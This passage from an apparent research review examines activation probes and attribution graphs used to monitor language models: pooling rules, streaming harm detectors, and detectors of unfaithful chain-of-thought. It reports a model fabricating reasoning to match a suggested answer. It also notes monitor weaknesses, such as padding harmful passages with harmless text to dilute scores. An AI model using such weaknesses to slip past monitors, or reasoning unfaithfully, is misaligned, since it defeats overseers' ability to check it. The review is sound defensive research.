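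A third approach is to discard the features' identities and compare summary statistics. This needs no labels and works for graphs of any size, but two different computations can have similar statistics.

### A classifier for faulty reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues developed circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), which builds one graph at the last token of each reasoning step and reduces it to a fixed set of summary statistics. These include how many features remain after pruning, how strong they are, how they are spread over the layers, how densely they connect, and how uncertain the model is about the next token. A classifier made of many small decision trees then scores how likely the step is to be wrong. The researchers tested CRV on mistakes in logic and mathematics, not refusal or deception, so it is relevant to safety only as a demonstration of the method.

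The researchers used logical expressions, arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A larger Llama model labeled every step correct or incorrect, and for logic and arithmetic, a program's label had to match. The researchers discarded all steps after the first error because a later calculation can be correct but still use a wrong number from an earlier step. The table gives AUROC values.

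| Task | Steps | Wrong | CRV | CRV, graph from the previous step | Best other method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.687 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.860 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

CRV does better than every alternative the researchers tried, but the probes may be an unusually weak comparison. On logic and word problems, the best layer for the linear probe was the token embedding, which contains no information about context. It's also unclear how much the graph's shape contributes. Removing the statistics on connections and paths lowers the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those on the strength and influence of features lowers it to 0.883.

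Even on arithmetic, CRV is far from usable as an alarm. When set to catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it also flags 37 per cent of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would detect 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

A graph built at the last token of a step doesn't explain how a wrong number inside that step arose, because the model is already predicting what comes after it. On word problems, the classifier does just as well with a graph built before the step begins. The mistake hasn't happened yet at that point, so the classifier may partly be recognising difficult problems.

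CRV also transfers poorly between tasks. It scored 0.570 on word problems after training on arithmetic, and 0.458 on logic, which is below chance, after training on word problems. A classifier trained on all three tasks nearly matched the classifier specialised for arithmetic and slightly exceeded the one for word problems, but fell to 0.652 on logic. If safety failures are equally varied, a graph classifier would need examples of each kind.

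In one arithmetic problem, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 14 and then multiplied it by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the signal to a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. The last layer is followed only by the choice of the next token, so the intervention probably just made "Multiply" less likely than "Add". This is causal evidence about the wrong word, but it doesn't explain why the model was about to multiply. In another case, the researchers corrected an error by strengthening a feature. They call the experiment a proof of concept and give no success rate.

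### Comparing the computation with the written reasoning

A correct step can still misrepresent how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out unaided, and told it that a person had got 4. Claude wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine, then multiplied it by 5. According to the graph, it had worked backwards by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for these numbers moved Claude away from 0.8, and a different suggestion led to reasoning that ended at the new number. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and suggestions didn't change the result.

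The researchers in that example knew what they were looking for. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the comparison for reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B. Its method, CIE-Scorer, first chooses a few tokens in each sentence, giving priority to those where the model was uncertain and where substituting another token changes the rest of the sentence or the predictions after it. It then traces a small graph from the last chosen token, with only the chosen positions as sources.

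A second neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector. CIE-Scorer compares these vectors with another set, obtained by averaging the model's layer-15 activations over each sentence. It treats each set as a network of sentences, linked by order and similarity, and looks for the best match between the two:

score = smallest value, over all matchings, of [α × difference in links + (1 − α) × difference in sentence vectors]

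The weight α is 0.4 or 0.5, and a high score means "unfaithful". On four sets of human-labelled reasoning, CIE-Scorer was 69 to 78 per cent accurate, compared with 53 to 74 per cent for a language model that judged the text. Shen and colleagues also ran CRV, which was 68 and 63 per cent accurate on two sets and ran out of memory on the others. CIE-Scorer traced 62 to 69 per cent fewer tokens than CRV and used roughly half the memory.

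The comparison needs some caution. Two of the paper's tables swap the results for a mathematics set and a biomedical set. The paper states an accuracy gain of 5.4 points on mathematics, but its main table gives 3.3. The methods may also not all have been tested on the same examples. On TruthfulQA, the accuracies of all ten methods that don't use circuits fit a test of 90 examples, but CIE-Scorer's 78.0 per cent doesn't, since 70 correct answers would give 77.8 and 71 would give 78.9.

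A more basic problem is that CIE-Scorer doesn't compare the computation with the text itself, because both sets of vectors come from the model's activations. Shen and colleagues also train it to give low scores to reasoning that people labelled faithful and high scores to the rest, but those people could see the text but not the computation. A high score therefore means that the reasoning resembles examples that looked unfaithful to a reader. A stronger test would be to change a circuit and check whether the answer changes accordingly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the cosine, but Shen and colleagues' study includes no interventions. It also has no classifier trained on the layer-15 vectors alone, so it doesn't show what the circuits add.

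### Patching steered refusals over many tokens

Activation patching usually measures effects on a single next token. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) extend it to whole responses from models steered by adding or subtracting a refusal direction. They study Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Their graphs connect attention heads and MLP layers and do not use transcoder features.

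They first let the steered model write a response. They then feed that same text through the steered and unsteered models and compare the next-token predictions at every response position:

m = logit of the steered model's choice − logit of the unsteered model's choice

The researchers leave out positions where both models choose the same token. To estimate how much each connection between components affects m, they use attribution patching, as Merrill and Srivastava did for attention heads. But they average the gradient over ten steering strengths, from one tenth to full. They then average the effects over positions and responses. They also repeat the procedure on text from the unsteered model.

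This measure uses a new pair of words at each position, so it stays usable after the opening of the response, unlike the "Sorry" minus "Sure" score. But the new pair may have little to do with refusal, because at some positions the two models may differ only in phrasing.

About 10 per cent of Gemma's connections (900 of 8,790) were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect. The figure was 11 per cent for Llama and 8 per cent for Qwen. For Gemma, random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect. Three ways of deriving the steering direction produced directions with low similarity (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42) but largely the same circuit. The overlap between a smaller circuit from one direction and a larger circuit from another was about 90 per cent or more.

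Because both models receive the same text, the method leaves out the effect of a change in wording, as does any experiment on fixed text. Steering can still affect later predictions through attention, because it changes the activations at earlier response tokens. Averaging over positions also removes the timing, so a connection that matters greatly for five tokens can receive the same score as one that matters slightly throughout. The scores for individual positions could instead be plotted as a trajectory.

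### What the graphs leave out

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much steering depends on attention patterns. When they kept every pattern as it was in the unsteered model while the steered model wrote, steering lost only 8.83 per cent of its effectiveness on average. Freezing the value vectors, the content that heads copy, reduced its effectiveness by 64 per cent. Attribution graphs also fix the attention patterns, but they may lose more by doing so. In Claude's delayed refusal, freezing the patterns reversed the outcome of an intervention. The results probably differ because steering supplies the refusal signal at every position, whereas in an ordinary refusal the heads have to combine the topic and the request from different parts of the text.

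Transcoder errors can end a trace. When Anthropic traced the harmful-request features backwards in the refused bomb request, the paths led mostly to error nodes, and the cause of the refusal remained unknown. The size of the error may also change from token to token, so a feature could seem to disappear from a sequence of graphs because the transcoder handles one passage badly. Plotting the share of influence from error nodes alongside the features would help expose such cases. CRV already includes a similar quantity among its statistics.

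Pruning at a threshold of 80 per cent can also remove many weak paths from the graph, even if they matter together. A path near the threshold can appear in one graph and be missing from the next after only a slight change.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They conclude that finding no dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

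## Combining token scores into a probe trajectory

Attribution graphs take too much work to build at every token, but a probe uses little enough compute to score every token. This produces hundreds or thousands of often conflicting scores, so a researcher needs a rule for combining them, which is called pooling.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, study pooling in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: the R1-distilled Llama, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models. Their probe uses the prompt and the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer will be harmful, with a high score meaning "harmful". The labels come from WildGuard, a separate classifier applied to the models' actual answers.

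### Three ways to read the scores

The simplest method uses the latest token's score. A running mean averages all the scores so far, and a cumulative maximum keeps the highest. The example below applies all three to an invented sequence.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token reading | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Running mean | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
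| Cumulative maximum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The running mean is smoother than the raw scores, but it responds less to each new score as the text grows. By token 1,000, no single score can move it by more than 0.001. The cumulative maximum reacts at once, but one false spike keeps it high for the rest of the response.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues get round this by taking the maximum before they compute the score. At each layer ℓ, a small neural network φ turns the activation into 256 numbers, and the probe keeps the highest value that each number has reached:

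u(t, ℓ) = entry-by-entry maximum of φ(h(1, ℓ)), …, φ(h(t, ℓ))

s(t, ℓ) = w(ℓ) · u(t, ℓ) + b(ℓ)

p(t) = σ(Σ over ℓ of α(ℓ) · s(t, ℓ) + c)

The last line combines 12 to 14 layers using learned weights α, so nobody has to search for the best layer. The score p(t) can fall even though the running maxima cannot, because some of the weights in w are negative. For example, with only two entries, weighted +1 and −1, a first token that gives 0.8 and 0.1 produces a score of 0.7. If the next token gives 0.2 and 0.7, the maxima become 0.8 and 0.7, and the score drops to 0.1.

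A fall in this trajectory therefore means that new evidence against harm has appeared, not that earlier evidence of harm has faded, because the first entry never drops below 0.8. New highs also become rarer as the response gets longer. If an entry's values were independent draws from one distribution, token t would set a new high with probability 1/t. Late in a long response, the cumulative maximum is therefore somewhat slow to change, like the running mean.

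### How much pooling helps

The last-token score, which ranges from 0 to 1, changes by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens. The researchers compare accuracy using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On WildGuardTest, AUROC averages 72.0 per cent for last-token reading, 91.3 per cent for average pooling and 92.5 per cent for maximum pooling.

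Those figures combine four kinds of training data, and the gap depends heavily on which kind the probe was trained on. The table shows the published results averaged over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing responses placed in a template | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Existing prompts and responses placed in a template | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
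| Existing messages in the model's chat format | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its answer | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

Last-token reading gains 32 points between the first row and the last, so much of its weakness comes from training on text unlike the text it monitors. A gap of about 10 points remains even with the best data. Comparing last-token reading with the average is the fairest test of pooling, because both use the same kind of statistical classifier, while the maximum uses the neural network described above.

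An earlier version of the study reported near-chance performance for average pooling because of a rounding error. The classifier subtracts two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, but BF16 numbers of that size are at least 8 apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, average pooling performs almost as well as taking the maximum.

### Features of a trajectory

The static probe uses only the final pooled score. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compute 55 features of the whole trajectory and pass them to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The next table shows some of these features for an invented trajectory of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

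| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Slope of the best-fitting straight line | 0.034 per token |
| Volatility | Variance of the changes between neighbouring tokens | 0.078 |
| Dwell time | Share of tokens above 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Phase changes | Differences between the averages of successive thirds | +0.55, −0.40 |
| Largest drop | Greatest fall from an earlier peak | 0.60 |
| Last-to-maximum ratio | Final score divided by the peak | 0.33 |

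The slope is close to zero because the rise and the fall cancel out, but the phase changes show both. Other features measure the jump between the prompt and the start of the thinking.

The researchers trained probes on four datasets and tested each on four, which gives 112 comparisons across the seven models. The forest's advantage depends on how well the static probe already performed.

| Static probe's AUROC | Comparisons | Average gain | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
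|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | 21.7 points | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80% | 29 | 6.8 points | 22 | 0 |
| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 17 | 14 |

### Does the shape explain the gain?

This pattern arises partly from how the gain is calculated. It is the forest's score minus the static probe's score, so it would be largest for the weakest probes even if the forest scored the same everywhere.

Some static probes also do worse than chance. On the Aegis dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B scores 30.7 per cent, and reversing its ranking would give 69.3 without any information about the trajectory. A forest trained on Aegis can learn that reversal, so its 93.3 per cent should be compared with 69.3 rather than 30.7. But reversal doesn't explain all of the gain. A forest trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix, reached 80.2 per cent on Aegis, although the probe ranks WildGuard's test cases in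 the right order, so training on that dataset is unlikely to teach the forest to reverse the ranking. For Gemma-4-31B, reversal would raise the score only from 46.2 to 53.8, and the same kind of forest reached 83.5.

Training on the target dataset also helps a lot. For the five models other than Gemma, the static probe averages 76.9 per cent on Aegis, a forest trained on WildGuardMix averages 81.6, and a forest trained on Aegis averages 88.8. According to the paper's description of its main protocol, the 21.7-point figure doesn't depend on training on the target dataset, but one appendix describes cross-validation on the test sets.

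A bigger problem is that the forest is trained on better labels. Its labels come from what the models did, whereas the static probe in these comparisons was trained only on existing texts in a template. The published WildGuardTest results allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over the seven models, the template-trained static probe scores 91.8 per cent, and adding the forest raises this to 96.4. A static probe trained on the models' own reasoning scores 96.0. Better training data alone therefore gives nearly all of the improvement on that test. The same check on Aegis would show whether trajectories add more when the data are unfamiliar.

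The most useful features for predicting harm include the final score, which is all the static probe uses, and the ratio of the final score to the peak score. Accuracy levels off with two of the six feature groups, and a general-purpose set of 22 time-series statistics does about as well as the 55 features. The forest's predictions seem to depend more on where the trajectory ends than on its finer shape.

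Several features require the finished reasoning, such as the average score in each third and the relative position of the peak. A live monitor could calculate them for the text so far, but the point where the first 5 per cent ends can't be located until the thinking is over. When the researchers kept only the first 5 per cent of the reasoning, AUROC was 90.6 per cent, compared with 94.4 for the whole chain. The median chain has 592 tokens, so the prompt and about 30 tokens of thinking supply most of the signal. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that the first thinking token already predicts refusal well.

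The strongest reason to monitor activations is that the written reasoning may look safe when the answer is harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found 508 such cases, which they call unfaithful. With the alarm set to flag 5 per cent of safe responses, the static probe caught only 38.4 per cent of them and the forest only 42.1 per cent. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.055 in one test and 0.22 in another). The label "unfaithful" is also doubtful. In one example, the model plans to write simulated abusive messages for research and then writes them. WildGuard classified the plan as safe and the messages as harmful, but the plan doesn't misrepresent what the model went on to do.

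### From short to long inputs

Production systems may have to search inputs a thousand times longer than these chains of thought. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its responses, but they also have to combine many token scores. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts only. The long test prompts surround a request with code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

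The probes differ mainly in how they pool:

- The mean probe averages the linear score of every token.
- The EMA (exponential moving average) probe, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, updates E(j) = 0.5 · s(j) + 0.5 · E(j−1), where s(j) is the score of token j, and reports the highest E.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, with learned weights proportional to exp(q · y(j)), where y(j) is the processed activation.
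- The MultiMax probe scores each token in several ways, takes the highest value for each, and adds them up.
- The rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest one.

Averaging can dilute a brief signal even within one sentence, and the effect is far worse over 900,000 tokens. If 200 of those tokens each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.002. Attention weights can preserve the signal over longer texts, but they eventually dilute it too. Suppose one token has an exponent of 10 and all the others have 0. It receives 96 per cent of the weight among 1,000 other tokens but only 2.4 per cent among 900,000.

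Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent over 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent over 900,000. The measured errors include both kinds of failure.

| Detector | False alarms, short | Missed attacks, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, long |
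|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| EMA | 1.0% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 15.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The results of Kramár and colleagues show that the attention probe missed most of the attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms, although they attribute its failure to too many false alarms. Training it on long prompts fixed this at 22 times the training cost. The rolling version did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts, because its ten-token window holds the same amount of text however long the prompt is. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found probes that resemble MultiMax.

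Rolling attention reliably beat the older probes across random starting points, but Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and the best design from the automated search. They also write that one variant outperforms all the language-model classifiers, but in their main table Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower overall errors. The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

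A rule based on the worst few tokens suits the long attacks, because the researchers made them by adding a short harmful request to a very large amount of code. But on conversations that gradually become malicious over several turns, the rolling attention probe missed 26 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Smoothing over sixteen tokens

A probe that follows a response has to give a score at every token, but training examples usually have one label for the whole exchange. If every token of a harmful exchange received the label "harmful", the probe would learn to flag greetings and punctuation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with this in two ways. During training they average the raw scores, or logits, over the latest 16 tokens:

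z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

They then weight the training loss at each token by a softmax, which gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores. The probe therefore learns mainly from the most suspicious passages of a harmful exchange. Combining smoothing and weighting worked best in a comparison on a fixed set of attacks.

Smoothing reduces the effect of a single alarming word but delays detection. Suppose the logit jumps from −4 to +4 when harm begins, and an alarm sounds above 0. The raw score crosses 0 at the first harmful token, and the 16-token average crosses it at the ninth. When the probe is in use, Cunningham and colleagues also apply an exponential moving average to the 16-token average. With a weight of 0.1 on each new value, a setting from later work on these probes, the alarm sounds at the sixteenth token.

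The computation is small. The researchers estimate that a probe reading 46 layers of width 4,096 needs about 377,000 operations per token. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which together add about 1 per cent to computation. The whole system refuses 0.036 per cent of production traffic, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't attribute that rate to smoothing alone.

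### Requiring evidence from several windows

Legitimate discussions of biology or chemistry contain many of the same words as dangerous requests, so a rule that looks for peaks can still raise false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to make the probe depend on evidence that persists. They keep the 16-token windows but train on the average of the eight highest:

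z(exchange) = (1/8) · Σ over the eight highest windows of z̄(t)

They add a penalty when scores vary widely across the more suspicious windows, which discourages isolated peaks. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful one may contain evidence in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

The first rule averages the eight highest windows, but a single token can still determine the score because the windows overlap. A token with a logit of 32 among zeros gives an average of 2 in each of the 16 windows that contain it, so the eight highest windows also average 2, the same as the single highest window. To require evidence from more than one token, the rule would need to average more than 16 windows or use windows that don't overlap. It does spread the training over eight windows instead of concentrating it on the highest, which may be why it helps.

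The improvement on chemical-weapons requests is modest. The table uses a version of AUROC that gives more weight to performance at low false-alarm rates.

| Pooling | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, as in the Gemini study | 70.1% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| 16-token average with softmax weighting | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
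| Eight highest windows with the penalty | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

For Llama, the last two results have standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.6 points, about as large as the gain over the second row. He, Sel and colleagues report a larger improvement elsewhere, a relative increase of 35.55 per cent in the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A rise from 50 to 68 per cent would be about that size. On more general high-stakes conversations, which average 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the gain over the earlier method was only 0.3 to 1.1 points.

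In the chemical tests, the choice of activation mattered more than the pooling rule. Probes on MLP outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream, which most of the studies discussed so far use. A trajectory that looks weak in the residual stream might therefore be clearer in the outputs of particular components.

Persistence is also an imperfect sign of harm. He, Sel and colleagues still see false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the scores stay high for many tokens although nobody has asked for anything dangerous. An attacker might add harmless text between the harmful passages to keep the averages low.

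## Detecting harm before a response is finished

A probe that scores a finished response can use the whole text. A streaming detector has to decide after every token whether to stop the model, using only the text so far, and it can't take back words that the user has already read. Waiting for more evidence may let more harmful text out, while acting on weak evidence cuts off harmless answers. Two recent detectors, Kelp and TRACE, use only representations. In JailbreakScope, He and colleagues proposed a combined probe-and-head detector but didn't test it.

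Researchers usually replay stored responses and count a response as flagged if its score crosses a threshold at any token. They summarise the results as streaming F1:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed harmful responses)

A perfect detector scores 1. The measure does not account for timing, so an alarm on the last word of a harmful answer counts as much as one on the first.

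### Kelp's running memory

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attach a small network to a frozen language model. At each token, the network compresses one layer's activation into a shorter vector x(t) and combines it with its memory of the response so far, s(t−1):

candidate = tanh(W · x(t) + U · (k ⊙ s(t−1)) + b)

s(t) = (1 − z) ⊙ s(t−1) + z ⊙ candidate

W, U and b are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network recomputes the vectors k and z at each token, and all their entries lie between 0 and 1. The vector k sets how much of the old memory enters the candidate, and z sets how far the candidate replaces that memory. If one entry of the memory is 0.2 and its candidate is 0.9, a z of 0.1 moves it to 0.27 and a z of 0.8 moves it to 0.76. The memory starts from a summary of the prompt. At each token, a linear classifier turns the current memory into a score, and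 a high score means "harmful".

Kelp also pushes the memory further in the direction it has just moved, which its developers describe as anticipating rising risk. In use, this makes each update about 0.05 per cent (1/2,048) larger, which is too little to anticipate a rise in risk.

The training rules matter much more. Kelp learns from labels for whole responses, so Li, Wu and colleagues train the last ten tokens towards the response's label and the first ten towards "safe", even in a harmful response. Between those ends, they penalise abrupt changes and any fall in the harm score. (As printed, the formula for the second penalty would punish rises in the harm score, presumably by mistake.)

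They tested each part on answers that Qwen3-8B wrote to prompts from the WildGuard dataset. A simple probe on each token had a streaming F1 of 0.50. Adding the memory raised the F1 of the verdict at the final token from 0.24 to 0.84, but streaming F1 only reached 0.51, so a detector can evidently learn to be right at the end of a response and still be unreliable before then. Adding the training rules as well raised streaming F1 to 0.83.

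### Cumulative risk in TRACE

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, match each activation to the nearest of 800 learned vectors, which they call concepts. They rate a concept by how often it turns up in harmful training responses:

p = (harmful responses with the concept + 10r) ÷ (all responses with the concept + 10)

Here r is the share of all training responses that are harmful. If r is 0.3 and a concept occurs in 40 responses, 30 of them harmful, p is 33 ÷ 50 = 0.66. The added terms keep a rare concept's rating close to r.

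A recurrent network similar to Kelp's then reads the activation along with its concept's rating, frequency and average activation. Its output q(t) estimates the probability that the response turns harmful at token t, given that it hasn't done so already. TRACE accumulates these values into a running risk:

R(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − q(i)), for i from 1 to t

If the first three values of q are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, R rises from 0.10 to 0.28 to 0.64, and the alarm sounds at the third token because R has passed 0.5. Unlike Kelp's score, R can never fall. Training compares only the final R with the response's label, so individual tokens don't need labels. As Garg and colleagues point out, the token where R crosses the threshold therefore doesn't establish where the harm began.

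The concepts add little to accuracy. A version that used only the activation had a streaming F1 of 0.844 on the WildGuard responses, against 0.837 for the full detector. The concepts are mainly useful as a record for auditors, but that record has large gaps. When the detector correctly flagged a response, about three-quarters of the concepts leading up to the alarm had no name that repeated labelling runs agreed on.

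### Kelp and TRACE on the same responses

Garg and colleagues ran both detectors on three models' answers to two sets of prompts, WildGuard and S-Eval. They reproduced the Kelp results shown in the middle columns, and the last column gives the original figures.

| Responses | Kelp F1 | TRACE F1 | Kelp false alarms | TRACE false alarms | Original Kelp F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.803 | 0.837 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.833 |
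| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 0.693 | 0.789 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.812 |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 0.735 | 0.734 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 0.896 | 0.935 | 10.9% | 7.9% | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 0.919 | 0.961 | 12.2% | 2.7% | 0.959 |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 0.904 | 0.918 | 7.8% | 4.2% | 0.903 |

In the first row, TRACE's advantage comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms, 65 among 1,441 safe responses compared with about 108 for Kelp. Kelp's published rates imply that it caught more of the 284 harmful responses, about 263 compared with 251 for TRACE. When Garg and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold to allow at most 5 per cent false alarms on validation data, TRACE caught more harmful responses in all six settings.

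Much of TRACE's lead over Kelp depends on Garg and colleagues' reproduction of Kelp. Against Kelp's original figures, TRACE is ahead in four settings, by 0.015 at most, and behind in two. Garg and colleagues followed Kelp's paper where it disagreed with the released code, which they say may partly explain the gap between the reproduced and original results. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 0.601 for Kelp on the first row's responses, though it took activations from the base version of Qwen3-8B instead of the chat model that wrote them. Its own detector scored 0.859 with the same base model.

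With thresholds set for 5 per cent false alarms, Kelp typically fires earlier than TRACE on the Qwen and InternLM responses to WildGuard prompts, while TRACE is earlier in the other four settings. On the InternLM responses, the two detectors catch almost the same share of harm, but Kelp's median alarm comes 3.7 per cent of the way through the response, compared with 27.9 per cent for TRACE. Some delay is unsurprising because TRACE may need to accumulate risk over many tokens, whereas one high score is enough to trigger Kelp.

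However, an early alarm may be a prediction of harm rather than a response to harmful text. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden states after an answer's first token to predict whether the whole answer would be harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had an F1 of 64 to 79 per cent on five test sets, apparently averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. Kelp might be making a similar prediction at token 37. Without labels marking where the harm begins, nobody can tell whether Kelp detected it sooner or predicted it from the request.

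### How length raises the risk of an alarm

In TRACE, small values of q accumulate in R even when nothing suspicious happens. If q stays at 0.001, R is 0.26 after 300 tokens, passes 0.5 at token 693 and reaches 0.86 after 2,000. To keep a harmless response below the 0.5 threshold, q has to average less than about 0.00034 over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.000035 over 20,000. Garg and colleagues used at most 2,048 tokens of each response, so their results don't show whether q would fall that far in longer text.

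A detector that fires on any single high score is also more likely to raise a false alarm as the text gets longer, just as maximum pooling is. If each token independently has a 0.0001 chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n tokens is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 9.5 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 86.5 per cent for 20,000. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent over 20,000 tokens would require a per-token rate of about one in two million.

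But neighbouring tokens are not independent. They share a topic and much of their context, and smoothing makes their scores even more alike. False alarms therefore tend to come in runs, and some harmless responses are far more likely to trigger one than others. The table compares three invented patterns of false alarms, each with an average rate of 0.0001 per token.

| Pattern of false alarms | Flagged within 1,000 tokens | Flagged within 20,000 tokens |
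|---|---|---|
| Independent at every token | 9.5% | 86.5% |
| In runs of 20 tokens | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Only in one safe response in 50, at a rate of 0.005 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The average rate per token is therefore not enough to predict how a detector will behave on long responses, so developers have to test the detector at the length they expect. The formula for R looks like the one for independent alarms, but it doesn't assume independence, because each q(t) already accounts for the earlier tokens. A well-trained network could lower q after a long harmless stretch.

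To see the effect of length, Garg and colleagues sorted the harmful and safe responses separately into five equal groups by length. With three models and two datasets, this gave 30 comparisons between TRACE and Kelp at the 5 per cent thresholds. TRACE caught a larger share of harmful responses in 24 comparisons and tied in two. Its false-alarm rate was lower than Kelp's in 11, equal in 11 and higher in eight.

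On S-Eval, most of each detector's false alarms fell in the longest fifth of the safe responses, so the false alarm rate in that group was more than 2.5 times the overall rate. A single average would hide this difference. Length may not be the only cause. More than half of Qwen's safe S-Eval responses are refusals, which tend to be short and are easy to recognise as safe. The longest responses probably include more full answers on sensitive subjects.

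### Training without knowing where harm begins

A label for a whole response doesn't mark the token where harmful content begins. When Wei and colleagues labelled every token of a harmful response "harmful", they got 137 false alarms among 467 safe S-Eval responses. Their own method, which adjusts the labels during training, reduced false alarms to 38 but increased missed harmful responses from 10 to 31.

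They start with the crude labels and then look at where the detector's own score rose during the previous pass through the data. For a harmful response, the new target at token t is

target(t) = β + (1 − β) × (rises up to token t ÷ all rises)

β is 1 on the first pass, then 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. Suppose the score rose by 0.1 at token 20 and by 0.3 at token 80, and was otherwise flat. With β at 0.5, the target is 0.5 before token 20, 0.625 from there to token 79, and 1 from token 80 onwards.

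This adjustment raised streaming F1 from 87.5 to 93.6 per cent. ADTGuard also has a component that chooses which four layers to read at each token, but adding it to a simple probe gained only 0.04 points. As with Kelp, the way the researchers supervised the tokens improved streaming performance the most. But the method is circular. If the detector has learned to judge the prompt, its score will rise at the first token, and the new targets will reinforce that mistake.

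Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found that a detector relied largely on the prompt to judge the response. HaloGuard is a separate language model with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the prompt and response as text. In its first training set, 97.8 per cent of the 144,721 harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so it could learn to predict the label from the prompt. When the researchers tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs. Kelp's rule that the first ten tokens are safe would also mislabel nearly all of those harmful responses.

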